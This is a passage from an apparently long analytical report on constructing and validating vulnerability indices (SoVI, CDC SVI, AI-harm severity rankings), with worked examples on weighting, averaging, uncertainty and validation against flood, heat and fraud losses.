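Depth is the share of documents that describe governance measures in detail, out of those that mention both the risk and the sector. The 0.1 ensures that brief mentions still count. If depth is 40% for finance and fraud, adjusted depth is 0.46, the square root of 0.20 × 0.46 is 0.30, and the gap is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

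Including depth makes the gap smaller in this example, even though most of the documents give finance only a passing mention. This happens whenever adjusted depth is greater than the sector share. The formula can therefore make a sector that few documents mention look better covered, although readers would expect a stricter test to do the opposite. Finance and health care still have the largest overall gaps on this version.

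### How averaging hides the direction of a gap

To get one score for each sector, Hung and colleagues take the *root mean square* of its 24 gaps. They square each gap, average the squares and take the square root:

Sector score = √(sum of squared gaps / 24)

Squaring deliberately gives large gaps extra weight. It also makes negative gaps positive, so documents that cover a sector more than its rating would suggest raise its score just as neglect does. The four sectors below are invented, and each faces four risks.

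| Sector | Gaps | Ordinary average | Root mean square | Root mean square with negative gaps set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Sectors A, C and D all score 0.30, although documents neglect the risks in A, concentrate on those in C, and neglect some in D while concentrating on others. An official who had only the scores might write new guidance for C, which needs it least. An ordinary average would keep the signs of the gaps, but it would also let plentiful attention to one risk in D cancel out neglect of another. Setting negative gaps to zero before squaring avoids both problems.

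This flaw affects public administration more than finance. More than half the documents in every broad category of risk mention public administration, so where its rating for a risk is 3, which normalizes to 0.5, the gap may well be negative. Fewer than 30% of the documents in any category mention finance, and its 17 ratings of 5 normalize to 1.0. Its gaps are therefore nearly all positive, and it would still be at the top of the ranking if the signs were kept.

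That ranking doesn't show that banks or their customers lack protection. The collection of documents generally excludes laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and finance and health care already have many such laws. A general rule requiring banks to refund scam victims would not count, though it would have helped the second widow more than a bill that names her bank's sector in passing. The ranking also gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order. MIT's *AI Governance* page describes the patterns as indicative and in need of further validation. The gap for finance is best treated as a reason to examine the banking rules themselves.

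### Indicators for a hospital, a school district and a town council

A regulator cannot determine from the ratings or the documents which hospital to inspect. Suppose two hospitals each use the same AI tool to help read 400 scans a day, and the tool is out of action for ten days. Without it, staff can read 300 scans a day at the first hospital and 100 at the second. The first ends the outage with a backlog of 1,000 scans and the second with 3,000. If each can then clear an extra 100 a day, patients at the first hospital wait up to ten days longer for the backlog to clear, and patients at the second up to 30. The hospitals have the same sector rating and the same exposure, but they differ in how many scans their staff can read without the tool, which an inspector can measure.

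The indicators below are candidates for measuring such differences.

| Indicator | Hospital | School district | Town council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Hours a day that someone watches for intrusions | Security staff per 10,000 pupils | Whether any employee or contractor has the job |
| Dependence on one vendor | Share of AI tools that come from the supplier of the medical records system | Share of pupil records that one company holds | Number of services that would stop if one supplier failed |
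| Manual fallback | Share of normal work that staff completed in the last drill without the software | Days needed to restore attendance and grading records from backups | Applications that staff can process by hand in a week |
| Appeal procedures | Days until a clinician reviews a disputed automated decision | Days to resolve a pupil's challenge to an AI cheating detector | Share of automated decisions that come with instructions for appealing |

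Several organizations already collect related figures. The American Hospital Association's technology survey asks hospitals which company supplies their main records system, and the US health department publishes reports of health data breaches affecting 500 or more people. The Consortium for School Networking surveys school districts about their technology staff, including those who handle security. In the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, state and local governments assess their own security, and the organizers publish combined results.

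These sources are more useful for assessing security and suppliers than manual fallback and appeals. A regulator would probably need the institution's own drill reports and case records to assess those. Watching staff work without the software for a morning would give better evidence of manual fallback than reading their emergency plan. Self-assessments also need checking, because a council has a reason to rate its own security generously.

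Even a well-measured indicator can be hard to interpret. A hospital may have a large security team because criminals attacked it last year, in which case the team's size would reflect past harm. Depending on one vendor can reduce some risks and increase others. A council with 12 employees may be much safer with a big supplier's security team than with one it could run itself, but all its services may stop at once if that supplier fails.

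Vendor dependence can also make a whole region vulnerable in a way that figures for single institutions don't show. Suppose 40 councils each have a different supplier, and each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, two councils a year lose their systems, and neighbors can lend them staff. If all 40 share one supplier with the same risk, the average is still two a year, but all 40 fail together about once in 20 years, and no neighbor can spare staff. A score based only on each council's own contracts would be the same in both cases, so the index also needs a count of how many nearby institutions share a supplier.

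Appeal procedures differ from the other three indicators because they mainly protect the people an institution serves. The second widow's bank refused her a refund, so it lost nothing from the scam. Similarly, a hospital that makes automated decisions hard to challenge may save money while its patients come to more harm. An index that averaged appeals with security staff would mix the harm an institution would suffer itself with the harm it would pass on, so a separate score for each would be clearer.

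Expert judgement is still needed for risks with few recorded incidents. For instance, no hospital has years of records on failures that arise when AI agents from different companies interact. But experts could rate descriptions of particular institutions instead of "health care" as a whole. A panel might compare a 25-bed rural hospital with one supplier and no security staff at night to an otherwise identical hospital with a security team on call. The difference between the ratings would show how much protection the experts think the team provides, and inspectors could later compare that estimate with what happened in real outages and attacks.

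## Weighting and combining the indicators

Once analysts have chosen their indicators, they must decide how much weight to give each one and whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Either decision can change which community ranks as most vulnerable, even when everyone accepts the data.

### Three towns in three different orders

Suppose an agency has money to protect one of three towns from voice-clone fraud. Fraudsters call town A constantly, but most banks there hold suspicious payments. Town B is average in every respect. Town C gets few calls, but its residents keep their savings in accounts without transfer limits and rarely get refunds. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

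| Town | Exposure | Sensitivity | Lack of adaptive capacity | Average with equal weights | Geometric mean | Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | **0.66** |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.57** | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The *geometric mean* multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. C ranks first with equal weights, B ranks first with the geometric mean, and A ranks first with a heavy weight on exposure.

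All three totals include exposure, so in the terms used so far they measure risk rather than vulnerability. Without exposure, the order is C, B, A under any weights, because C has the highest sensitivity and the least adaptive capacity, while A has the lowest sensitivity and the most adaptive capacity. With separate scores, the agency could also see that it should block calls in A and get C's banks to hold payments.

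Town B can't come first in any weighted average. The midpoint between A and C is 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50, which is at least as high as B on all three scores, so either A or C always beats it. Weighted averages tend to favor places with one extreme score over those with moderately high scores on every indicator.

### Where the weights come from

Weights determine how much a change in one indicator counts relative to the same change in another. With weights of 0.6 on exposure and 0.2 on sensitivity, a rise of 0.1 in exposure counts as much as a rise of 0.3 in sensitivity. *A Comparative Analysis of Disaster Risk, Vulnerability and Resilience Composite Indicators* (Beccari, 2016) reviews 106 indices and records how their developers chose the weights.

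| Source of the weights | Number of indices | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 44 | Every indicator, or every group of indicators, matters equally |
| Formal exercises with experts or stakeholders | 19 | Participants know what matters and can express it in numbers |
| Principal component analysis | 17 | Correlations between indicators show how to combine them |
| The makers' own judgement | 13 | The makers have read the literature correctly |
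| Regression | 4 | The outcome used to fit the weights is a good record of harm |

The other nine used less common methods or no weights at all.

Giving every indicator equal weight makes a subject count for more when it has more indicators. If an index of fraud vulnerability has three indicators of savings and one of bank refunds, savings make up three quarters of the score. Some of the indices in Beccari's review instead weight each group of indicators equally, which would give savings and refunds half each. Neither rule is more neutral than the other. The choice of rule can matter a lot, as when a change in how the CDC's index adds up its themes reduced the weight of minority status from a quarter to a sixteenth.

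Principal component analysis bases its weights on how the indicators vary together, so it can miss an indicator that matters a great deal. For example, if the law in every district makes customers bear fraud losses, the analysis can't use that rule because it doesn't vary, even though it harms every victim. The weights can seem objective because they come from the data, but the analyst still has to decide how much each component counts. Ten of the 17 indices weight the components equally, as SoVI does, and three weight them by the share of variance they explain.

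Experts can consider things that the data leave out. The most common formal method in Beccari's review, used in eight indices, is the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, in which experts compare indicators two at a time. Suppose a fraud expert rates savings as three times as important as refunds, refunds as twice as important as family support, and savings as three times as important as family support. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that savings are six times as important as family support. The method calculates the weights that best fit the answers, here about 59% for savings, 25% for refunds and 16% for family support, and measures how inconsistent the answers are.

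The question of which indicator matters more has no clear answer unless it specifies amounts. An expert may reasonably think that savings matter more than refunds in general, but also that raising a bank's refund rate from 10% to 90% would help its customers more than an extra $200 in savings. It would be better to describe two customers to the expert and ask which would suffer more from the same scam call.

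People who have experienced the harm often know things that experts don't. Someone who spent months getting a benefits decision reversed may give more weight to the length of an appeal than an official would. But a workshop to set the weights reaches only people who can attend, and a man who has just lost his home care may not be able to. If money depends on the result, participants also have a reason to give more weight to whatever their own district lacks.

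Analysts can also fit the weights to outcomes, which avoids relying on anyone's opinion. They collect records of losses, use a regression to estimate how much each indicator adds to them, and use those estimates as weights. This is appealing because it ties the score to actual harm, but only four of the 106 indices used regression, and some of those fitted the weights to another index instead of to losses.

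Fitting weights by regression can go badly wrong when some victims don't report their losses. Suppose fraudsters defraud 10 in every 1,000 people in two groups. Half the victims in the first group report it, but only one in ten in the second, perhaps because the police don't speak their language. The records then show five losses per 1,000 in the first group and one in the second, so the regression estimates that limited English lowers the risk of fraud. Weights fitted to past AI harms can also become outdated when the systems change.

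For a single harm with a single measure, such as the share of savings lost to fraud, the right weights are a factual matter that good records could in principle settle. An index that covers several harms also requires a judgement about how bad each one is, and regression cannot provide that.

### When strengths make up for weaknesses

*Compensability* is the degree to which a low value on one indicator can cancel a high value on another. In a weighted average the indicators compensate for one another at a fixed rate:

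Average = w₁E + w₂S + w₃L

Geometric mean = E^w₁ × S^w₂ × L^w₃

E is exposure, S is sensitivity, L is lack of adaptive capacity, and the weights add up to one. In the geometric mean, the rate at which one indicator offsets another depends on their scores, and a score of zero on any indicator makes the total zero. That suits exposure, because residents of a town that gets no scam calls can't lose money to them.

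Analysts sometimes choose a geometric mean so that several good results can't mask one serious problem. Because the geometric mean falls sharply when any one score is low, this works only if low scores are bad. If high scores indicate greater vulnerability, one good result can mask several serious problems. Town A's low sensitivity, for example, puts it last in the vulnerability ranking despite its exposure of 0.9.

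The analyst can reverse this by taking the geometric mean of each town's strengths (one minus each score) and subtracting the result from one:

A: 1 − ∛(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.64

B: 1 − ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50

C: 1 − ∛(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.68

Town B ranked first under the geometric mean of the original scores but now ranks last. An index's documentation should therefore state whether its geometric mean combines weaknesses or strengths.

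The best guide to which form to use is how the protections work in practice. Some protections can substitute for each other. The second widow, for example, would have kept her savings if her bank had either stopped the payment or refunded it. If a bank fails to stop 90% of scam payments but refuses only 10% of refunds, and the two are independent, a customer who falls for a scam loses money 9% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct 9%, whereas averaging them gives 50%.

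Other protections are useful only together. A man whose benefits have stopped may need both to see the notice before the deadline and to find a lawyer. If he has a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second, he has a 9% chance of both. The analyst should multiply the strengths of such protections, because averaging them would again give 50% and make him look much safer than he is.

Most of the indices in Beccari's review don't make such distinctions. Of the 74 that arrange their indicators in a hierarchy, 59 only take an arithmetic or geometric mean at each level, and the other 15 also include an equation for risk, vulnerability or adaptive capacity. A plain sum also can't show how identities interact, for example when being both disabled and a migrant creates a problem that neither creates alone.

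The choice of scale also limits how the indicators can be combined. SoVI's z-scores are negative for every below-average county, so analysts can't use them in a geometric mean. Rescaling each indicator from 0 to 1 avoids negative numbers, but the place that scores lowest on any indicator then gets a geometric mean of zero, even if it has serious problems on the others.

*A Method for Constructing a Social Vulnerability Index*, a paper on hurricane storm surges, avoids weights by using *Pareto ranking*. One place ranks above another only if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. The places that no other place outranks form the first, most vulnerable group. The analyst then removes them and repeats the process with the remaining places until all have been grouped.

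Towns A, B and C would all be in the first group, since each is worse than the others on something. A fourth town with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would be in the second group, because B is worse on all three measures. This grouping is hard to dispute, but an agency that can afford to help only one town still has to choose among three. The problem grows with the number of measures, because with ten or more, nearly every place is worse than the others on at least one.

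### How far rankings depend on the method

An analyst can test how much these choices matter by rebuilding the index in several reasonable ways and comparing the results. Only 20 of the 106 disaster indices in Beccari's review came with any such analysis. Nine of them tried different weights, three tried different ways of combining the indicators, and two gave an estimated error for the scores.

Beccari found one comprehensive analysis, of SoVI. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Social Vulnerability Index*, Schmidtlein, Deutsch and colleagues (2008) first calculated the index for areas of different sizes in South Carolina and with fewer variables. They then built 54 versions each for Charleston, Los Angeles and New Orleans. With smaller areas, the components explained less of the variance and the scores spread out more, but the general picture of who was vulnerable stayed fairly stable. The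 index's sensitivity to particular choices differed somewhat among the three places. Susan Cutter, who led the work on the original SoVI, was one of the researchers.

A fairly stable general picture may be enough for a planner who wants to know which parts of a city need attention. It is less reassuring for an agency that funds tracts by rank, since a tract can lose its funding by moving a few places.

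Eric Tate's *Social Vulnerability Indices* (2012) compared the three most common index designs by varying several choices at once. In a *deductive* index, the analyst picks a short list of indicators and combines them directly. A *hierarchical* index, like the CDC's, first sorts the indicators into themes. An *inductive* index, like SoVI, derives its factors from a large set of variables.

| Design | Choice that affects the ranks most |
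|---|---|
| Deductive | How the analyst transforms the raw data, for example into percentages or densities |
| Hierarchical | The weights |
| Inductive | Which indicators go in, and the size of the areas |

Tate found the hierarchical design the most accurate and the inductive design the most precise. Nobody can observe vulnerability directly, so Tate judged accuracy by how close an index's ranks were to the typical result across alternative versions of the index, and precision by how closely those versions agreed. An index could do well on both and still fail to identify the people who suffer most.

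The results also suggest that people who build a hierarchical index of AI harm should test several sets of weights, while those who use factor analysis should focus more on which indicators they include.

Tate's *Uncertainty Analysis for a Social Vulnerability Index* (2013) examined one hierarchical index in more detail. It used a *Monte Carlo* analysis, which recalculated the ranks many times while randomly varying the choice of indicators, the scale of analysis, errors in the census data, transformations, normalization and weights. The ranks were highly uncertain. In about a third of the census tracts, the index's rank was also biased, meaning that it differed systematically from the ranks produced by the alternative versions.

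The ranks became less certain as vulnerability rose. This is the most troubling result because agencies use these indices mainly to find the most vulnerable places.

### The dispute over SoVI

*Evaluating social vulnerability indicators* (Spielman, Tuccillo and colleagues, 2020) went further and advised against using SoVI for policy. The researchers calculated the index 21 times with the same 28 variables, changing only which counties they included. One version covered the whole country, ten each covered one Federal Emergency Management Agency region, and ten each covered a single state or small group of states within one of those regions. A county in Georgia, for instance, got three scores, from analyses of the whole country, eight southeastern states, and Georgia alone.

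Spielman and colleagues found that the index could give the same place strikingly different results from the same data, depending on which other counties were in the analysis. A consistent index would rank Georgia's counties in much the same order each time. The results vary because the components depend on correlations across all the counties analyzed. Mobile homes might be associated with poverty in one state and with retirement in another, so adding or removing states changes the factors and therefore the scores.

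They also found that some variables moved the score in the wrong direction. A higher unemployment rate should make a county more vulnerable, but it lowered the score in many of the 21 versions. In *Reproduction of Spielman et al.’s 2020 Evaluation of the Social Vulnerability Index*, Smith, Holler and Heo (2023) reran the analysis and matched the national scores for all 3,143 counties to two decimal places, and their output shows how the reversal happens.

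Unemployment has a positive coefficient in two of the national version's eight components (0.20 and 0.09) and a negative one in the other six. The index is the sum of the components, so unemployment's overall coefficient is the sum of all eight, −0.15. A county with unemployment one standard deviation higher than an otherwise identical county therefore scores 0.15 points lower. Poverty's overall coefficient is +0.34, which has the expected sign.

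The unemployment effect is small. Eight uncorrelated components, each with a standard deviation of 1, add up to a score with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so 0.15 is about a twentieth of that. Counties with high unemployment also tend to have other problems that raise their scores. Still, lowering a county's unemployment and changing nothing else would raise its measured vulnerability.

Weighting each component in proportion to the variance it explains would change the effect of unemployment from slightly negative to slightly positive, with about the same magnitude. Whether unemployment counts as a weakness or a strength therefore depends on a choice that index makers often treat as a technical detail.

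Smith and colleagues also found that a table in Spielman and colleagues' paper is misleading for five variables, including income and rent. Both teams reversed these variables before the analysis so that higher values always meant more vulnerability, but the table listed their expected signs as if they had not been reversed. Unemployment was not one of the five, so this error does not affect the finding about it.

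SoVI's defenders reply that vulnerability differs from place to place. A large Hispanic population may be associated with isolation in northern Florida but with strong local support in Miami, where Hispanic residents are the majority. An index that gave the same answer everywhere would miss this, so they expect scores to change. They add that SoVI's makers drew on what had happened in past disasters and were not trying to build the most statistically robust scale, and that the index has proved useful in studies of particular disasters. The stability that Schmidtlein and colleagues found also counts in its favor.

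The reply about local differences is a good argument for studying each region separately. It doesn't help a national agency, which needs a single set of scores and has no obvious way to tell which of three conflicting ranks is right for a county in Georgia. It also doesn't explain why higher unemployment should make a county safer. A stronger defense is that the index was useful in past disasters, but the evidence for that has to come from records of losses, because rebuilding the index in different ways can't show which version is right.

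The code that Spielman and colleagues used sets the direction of each component automatically. The official instructions leave this to the analyst, who might correct some errors, which also counts in SoVI's favor. But reversing a whole component to correct one variable can give another the wrong direction, as happened with renters in the 2010–14 version.

### Publishing a range of ranks

An agency can show the uncertainty by publishing a range of ranks for each place. It first lists every choice that a reasonable analyst could make differently, such as the indicators, the scaling, the weights and the method of combining them. It then picks an option for each choice at random, recalculates all the ranks, and repeats this a few thousand times. Varying all the choices together matters because they interact. For example, weights that make little difference to an arithmetic mean may make a large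 difference to a geometric mean.

For the three towns, suppose each weight can be anything from 20% to 60%, and every combination that adds up to 100% is equally likely.

| Town | First with a weighted average | First with a weighted geometric mean | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | 8% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 0% | 51% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 71% | 41% | 1 to 3 |

The percentages are more useful than the ranges, which show only that every town can come first or last. Town A comes first only if exposure is weighted heavily, and town B only with a geometric mean. If the agency counts both methods equally, C comes first in 56% of versions. C is therefore the best single choice, but its lead is too small to justify ignoring the other two.

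These percentages depend on which versions the agency includes, so they are not the probability that a town is the most vulnerable. Adding ten versions of the geometric mean, for example, would raise B's percentage. The agency should therefore publish the list of choices with the ranks and leave out any version that nobody would defend.

When an index ranks hundreds of places, the range of each place's rank across versions of the index can guide decisions. Suppose a state can fund fraud prevention in 100 of its 1,000 census tracts. One tract ranks 40th and stays between 25th and 70th in nearly every version, so it should get the money. Another ranks 95th but moves between 30th and 410th, so the state could send someone to talk to the local banks and legal aid office before deciding. That would probably cost less than funding the wrong tract.

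### Who decides how bad a harm is

The same dispute has appeared in research on AI incidents. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of AI harm by severity without assigning each an exact severity value. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. The annotations record the type of harm and the group that suffered it.

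Vei and colleagues put nine groups in order of severity. From least to most severe, these are artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. They present this order only as an illustration, and they let anyone who uses the method substitute another. For each type of harm, they plot how the incidents are distributed across the nine groups and take the area under the curve. The result works out as:

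Score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, physical harms score 0.73, and financial and business harms score lowest, at 0.51.

Severity here depends on who is harmed, not how badly, so a minor inconvenience to the general public counts as 9 and a worker's death as 5. Government also ranks above vulnerable groups, although the method is meant to reflect the experience of people harmed by AI.

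Averaging the ranks treats every step between groups as equal, although Vei and colleagues say that the method uses only the order of the groups and makes no assumption about the distance between them. For example, moving a harm from artists to subjects raises the score as much as moving it from vulnerable groups to government. The score also doesn't measure concentration, though they intend it to. A harm that falls only on workers, the middle group, scores 0.5, and so does one that falls evenly on all nine groups.

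The order of the groups largely determines the ranking of harms. Vei and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest scores that any order could produce, and the scores for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Their illustrative order, with government and the general public at the top, gives these harms a score almost at the maximum. Reversing the order would change each score to one minus its original value, so financial harms would come first and political harms last.

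They nevertheless describe the ranking as robust, because it hardly changed when they randomly altered the order of the groups, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher between the original and altered versions. However, they made at most five swaps, each between two neighboring groups, such as businesses and investors, and a single swap can change a score by no more than 0.11. The test shows that small disagreements about the order don't matter much. It doesn't cover larger ones, and people may well disagree about whether harm to the general public is the most severe kind or the least.

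An index of vulnerability to several AI harms would need a similar judgement, for example about how a loss of privacy compares with an injury. The comparison depends heavily on the person, so any single weight for privacy averages over people who would be affected very differently. Most people would find it a nuisance if an AI system revealed their home address, but a woman hiding from a violent former husband might consider it worse than a broken wrist.

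Researchers can supply some of the facts, such as how often leaked addresses lead to stalking and how long injuries last, but they have no special authority on which outcome is worse. People who have lived through these harms have a much better claim to judge that, provided the agency seeks out those who wouldn't come to a workshop. Those people will still disagree with each other, so a publicly accountable body, such as a legislature or regulator, should make the final choice and explain it.

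That body often won't need an exact weight. Suppose AI systems cause four injuries and 30 leaked addresses a year in one district, and two injuries and 50 leaked addresses in another. The first district is worse off as long as an injury counts for more than ten leaked addresses. If the body publishes that threshold, people only have to judge whether an injury is worse than ten leaked addresses. If nearly everyone thinks it is, the first district should get help first, even if they can't agree on how much worse it is.

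## How well hazard indices predict disaster losses

An index can have sensible weights and stable ranks and still misidentify which places will suffer most. Testing this requires comparing its scores with records of real disasters, which researchers have done far less often than they have built new indices. So far, the scores have predicted slow recovery and illness in hot weather better than property damage or deaths in storms.

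### How the test works

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure behaves as it should if it captures the intended concept. To test it, a researcher first chooses an outcome that vulnerability should affect. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, recommend completing the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then". For the two widows, it could end "you lose a larger share of your savings to the same scam call".

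The researcher also has to control for exposure, because poor districts often lie in more dangerous places. Suppose deep water damages 35% of the homes it reaches and shallow water damages 10%, whoever lives there. If a flood brings deep water to 80% of homes in a city's poor tracts and 20% in its rich ones, and shallow water to the rest, it will damage 30% of homes in the poor tracts and 15% in the rich ones. The difference comes entirely from water depth, so adding a vulnerability score would not improve a prediction based on depth.

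A regression makes the same comparison across many tracts:

log(outcome) = a + b × water depth + c × vulnerability score + error

The index passes the test if c is positive and too large to attribute to chance. Neighboring tracts often have similar losses for reasons the equation leaves out, which can make weak results look strong. A *spatial regression* accounts for that similarity.

Rufat and colleagues searched for articles from 2008 to 2017 on social vulnerability indices and found 116, of which only 11 tested an index or its indicators against disaster outcomes. About half of the 11 controlled for the hazard, and one accounted for similarity between neighbors. Fekete's 2009 study of German river floods, for example, found that home ownership helped explain which households had to leave home and that age helped explain which ones used emergency shelters. The study didn't control for flooding,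 so some of the pattern may reflect where people lived.

### Hurricane Sandy

Rufat and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012. They used records from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to calculate four outcomes for each census tract:

- applicants for federal assistance, as a share of residents
- renters with damaged belongings, as a share of renter households
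- flood-damaged homes, as a share of all homes
- verified damage to buildings, divided by the median house value

They compared SoVI, the CDC's index, an index with weights from an earlier expert survey, and a set of *profiles*, which sort tracts into five types instead of giving each a score. The table shows the results for the three indices after controlling for water depth and similarity between neighbors. A dash means the result could easily be due to chance.

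| Outcome | SoVI | Expert-weighted index | CDC SVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance applicants | +0.14 | +0.04 | – |
| Damaged homes | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Property loss | – | – | −0.14 |
| Affected renters | – | +0.39 | −0.22 |

The outcomes are logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.14 means that a one-point rise in a tract's SoVI score is associated with about 15% more applicants. Rufat and colleagues don't state whether the indices share a common scale, so only the signs of the coefficients can be compared across columns. None of the three indices predicted property loss in the expected direction. The CDC's index had the wrong sign on three outcomes and no clear relationship with the fourth.

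Rufat and colleagues conclude that the indices explained assistance applicants best, because those regressions fit the data most closely. Most of that fit comes from including neighboring areas in the model. SoVI and water depth together account for only 2% of the variation in applicants, while the spatial version accounts for about 69%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also ran more than 100 tests, so about one would pass their 1% threshold by chance. After correcting the threshold for this, the only positive result left in the table is for renters, using the expert-weighted index.

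Some themes within the indices predicted losses better than the total scores did. SoVI's age factor was associated with more applicants, more damaged homes and more affected renters. The expert-weighted index's theme for access and functional needs, which covers nursing home residents, Social Security income, limited English and households without a car, was associated with the same three outcomes. SoVI's factor for renters and people without cars was associated with more applicants but fewer damaged homes and affected renters. Rufat and colleagues mapped this factor and found high scores in Manhattan, where many well-off people rent and take the subway.

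The profiles performed best, and Rufat and colleagues recommend them. Tracts with many older people, nursing home residents, vacant homes and mobile homes did worse on all four outcomes than tracts with a medium profile. At the same water depth, they had about 60% more applicants and nearly four times the share of affected renters. These effects are large, but they come from one type of place. Vacant homes and retired people are common in beach towns, so the profile may partly identify tracts near the sea, where waves do damage that water depth doesn't measure.

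The profile closest to the usual picture of vulnerability, with high poverty, many renters and little education, predicted losses much less well. It was clearly worse than the medium profile only for property loss, and that result doesn't hold at the stricter threshold.

### Why the choice of outcome matters

Wealthy owners can lose more property than poor renters and still recover much sooner. Suppose the same flood reaches an owner and a renter:

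| | Owner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to own property | $90,000 | $6,000 |
| Insurance payment | $80,000 | $0 |
| Savings before the flood | $200,000 | $3,000 |
| Uninsured loss as a share of savings | 5% | 200% |
| Time until settled in a permanent home | 3 months | 14 months |

An index that rates the renter as more vulnerable correctly predicts the outcomes in the last two rows, but not dollars of damage. Similarly, *Measure and spatial identification of social vulnerability, exposure and risk*, a study of Japan, gives large cities low vulnerability scores because their residents should recover better, but warns that a disaster there could still cause heavy losses.

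Rufat and colleagues divided property loss by house values because they expected this problem. This only partly solves it, because the numerator is total damage to buildings in the tract, which omits renters' belongings and grows with the number of houses. Dividing by house value also favors the expert-weighted index, which counts low house values as a sign of vulnerability, but that index still didn't predict the losses.

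Measures of recovery fit the concept of vulnerability better, and the indices have predicted them better. Rufat and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Finch, Emrich and Cutter that found people returned more slowly after Hurricane Katrina to the parts of New Orleans with higher SoVI scores. The correlation was modest, at −0.3. The CDC's researchers measured recovery in the same city by the return of mail delivery. *A Validity Assessment of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Freelander, Scroggins and Flanagan, 2024) reports that poorer tracts with moderate flooding recovered more slowly than better-off tracts nearby with deeper water.

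### The CDC's reply

Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues, who made the CDC's index, objected to the Sandy test. *On the Validity of Validation* (2020) questions whether applications for federal aid measure vulnerability, since the people who need aid most may be least able to get through the paperwork. This objection is strong, and Rufat and colleagues also left out tracts with no recorded outcome, so a flooded neighborhood where everyone gave up on applying would not appear in the test. Fewer applications from renters in the most vulnerable tracts could also explain the CDC index's negative result for renters.

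Flanagan and colleagues also found errors in the data file they received from Rufat. Of its 1,205 tracts, 201 in New York (about one in six) had a flood depth of zero although FEMA's map showed water there. Depth is the control for exposure, so errors in it can make an index look better or worse than it is, depending on which tracts they affect.

Their explanation for the damage result is less convincing. They write that a negative relationship with damage is no surprise, because expensive homes stand along the ocean and poorer communities live further inland. That may well be true, but an official who used the index to predict damaged homes would still have looked in the wrong places. They also argue that no single outcome can represent social vulnerability, and that researchers should test the index over many events together with local officials. Testing many events is sensible, but the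 index's makers need to name suitable outcomes in advance. Otherwise they can blame the outcome each time a test fails, and no result can count against the index.

Flanagan and colleagues concede in their commentary that the CDC's index did not identify the most vulnerable people in the Sandy study. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2020), in *Answer to the CDC*, quote this as agreement with their findings and conclusions. That overstates the agreement, because Flanagan and colleagues also warn readers against concluding from one event that the index is poor in all contexts. The objection in the reply's subtitle, "Validation Must Precede Promotion", is harder to answer, because agencies were already using the index widely.

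### Heat, storms and COVID-19

Freelander and colleagues, who work on the index at the CDC, later reviewed tests of its versions from 2000 to 2018. They judged that it performs well overall, especially for recovery and for widespread or lasting emergencies, but poorly for deaths in sudden disasters.

| Event | Result for the CDC's index |
|---|---|
| Extreme heat in Georgia | Each 10% rise in a county's ranking went with 31% more heat deaths and 18% more emergency visits |
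| Asthma emergencies | The index predicted visits overall, but its strength varied between counties |
| HIV testing after Sandy | Testing fell more in vulnerable areas, though physical damage seemed to matter more |
| Deaths in Sandy | No significant relationship |
| Deaths in the April 2011 tornadoes | No evidence that vulnerability changed the risk |

Their explanation is that a tornado endangers everyone in its path, whatever their income. Alternatively, these events may have caused too few deaths for a test to detect a difference, and the tornado study did have wide margins of error. However, *Social vulnerability and the natural and built environment*, a study of Texas floods, found that casualties were more likely where socially vulnerable people lived, after controlling for rainfall and flood duration. Heat may explain part of the Georgia result, because Freelander and colleagues mention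 no adjustment for temperature and the more vulnerable counties may also have been hotter.

Some of the evidence in the review has little to do with harm. Freelander and colleagues count it in the index's favor that it has almost no correlation with the land area of a census tract, but the same would be true of a column of random numbers. Their table of results leaves out the Sandy test by Rufat and colleagues. *Evolution of Long‐Term Social Vulnerability After Tropical Cyclones in the United States* reports that recent work has confirmed the index's performance, but the work it cites comes from the CDC team that makes the index.

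During the COVID-19 pandemic, 28 states and the District of Columbia used the index, alone or with other methods, to distribute tests or vaccines. Freelander and colleagues report no test of the index against COVID-19 infections or deaths. They were still validating the revised 2020 version in 2024.

### Floods in Italy and the United States

*Ranking the wrong places* (Blando, 2026) tested the European Union's Local Vulnerability Index, which has 49 components and scores areas about the size of an Italian province. The study separated the question of where flood damage will occur from the question of which places lose more when the same flood reaches them. Earlier studies often mixed the two.

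Blando rebuilt several rankings as of each year from 2010 to 2020 and checked where damage occurred afterwards. On average, the ten Italian provinces the index ranked most vulnerable suffered 16% of the later damage. Ten provinces picked at random would have suffered 20%, and the ten ranked highest on Italy's flood hazard map suffered 44%. The map's figure may be too high because Blando used the 2021 edition, which officials may have revised after some of the floods. In a separate check with the 2017 edition, the provinces ranked highest by an average of the map and the index suffered 24% of the damage after 2014, compared with 5.5% for those ranked highest by the index alone.

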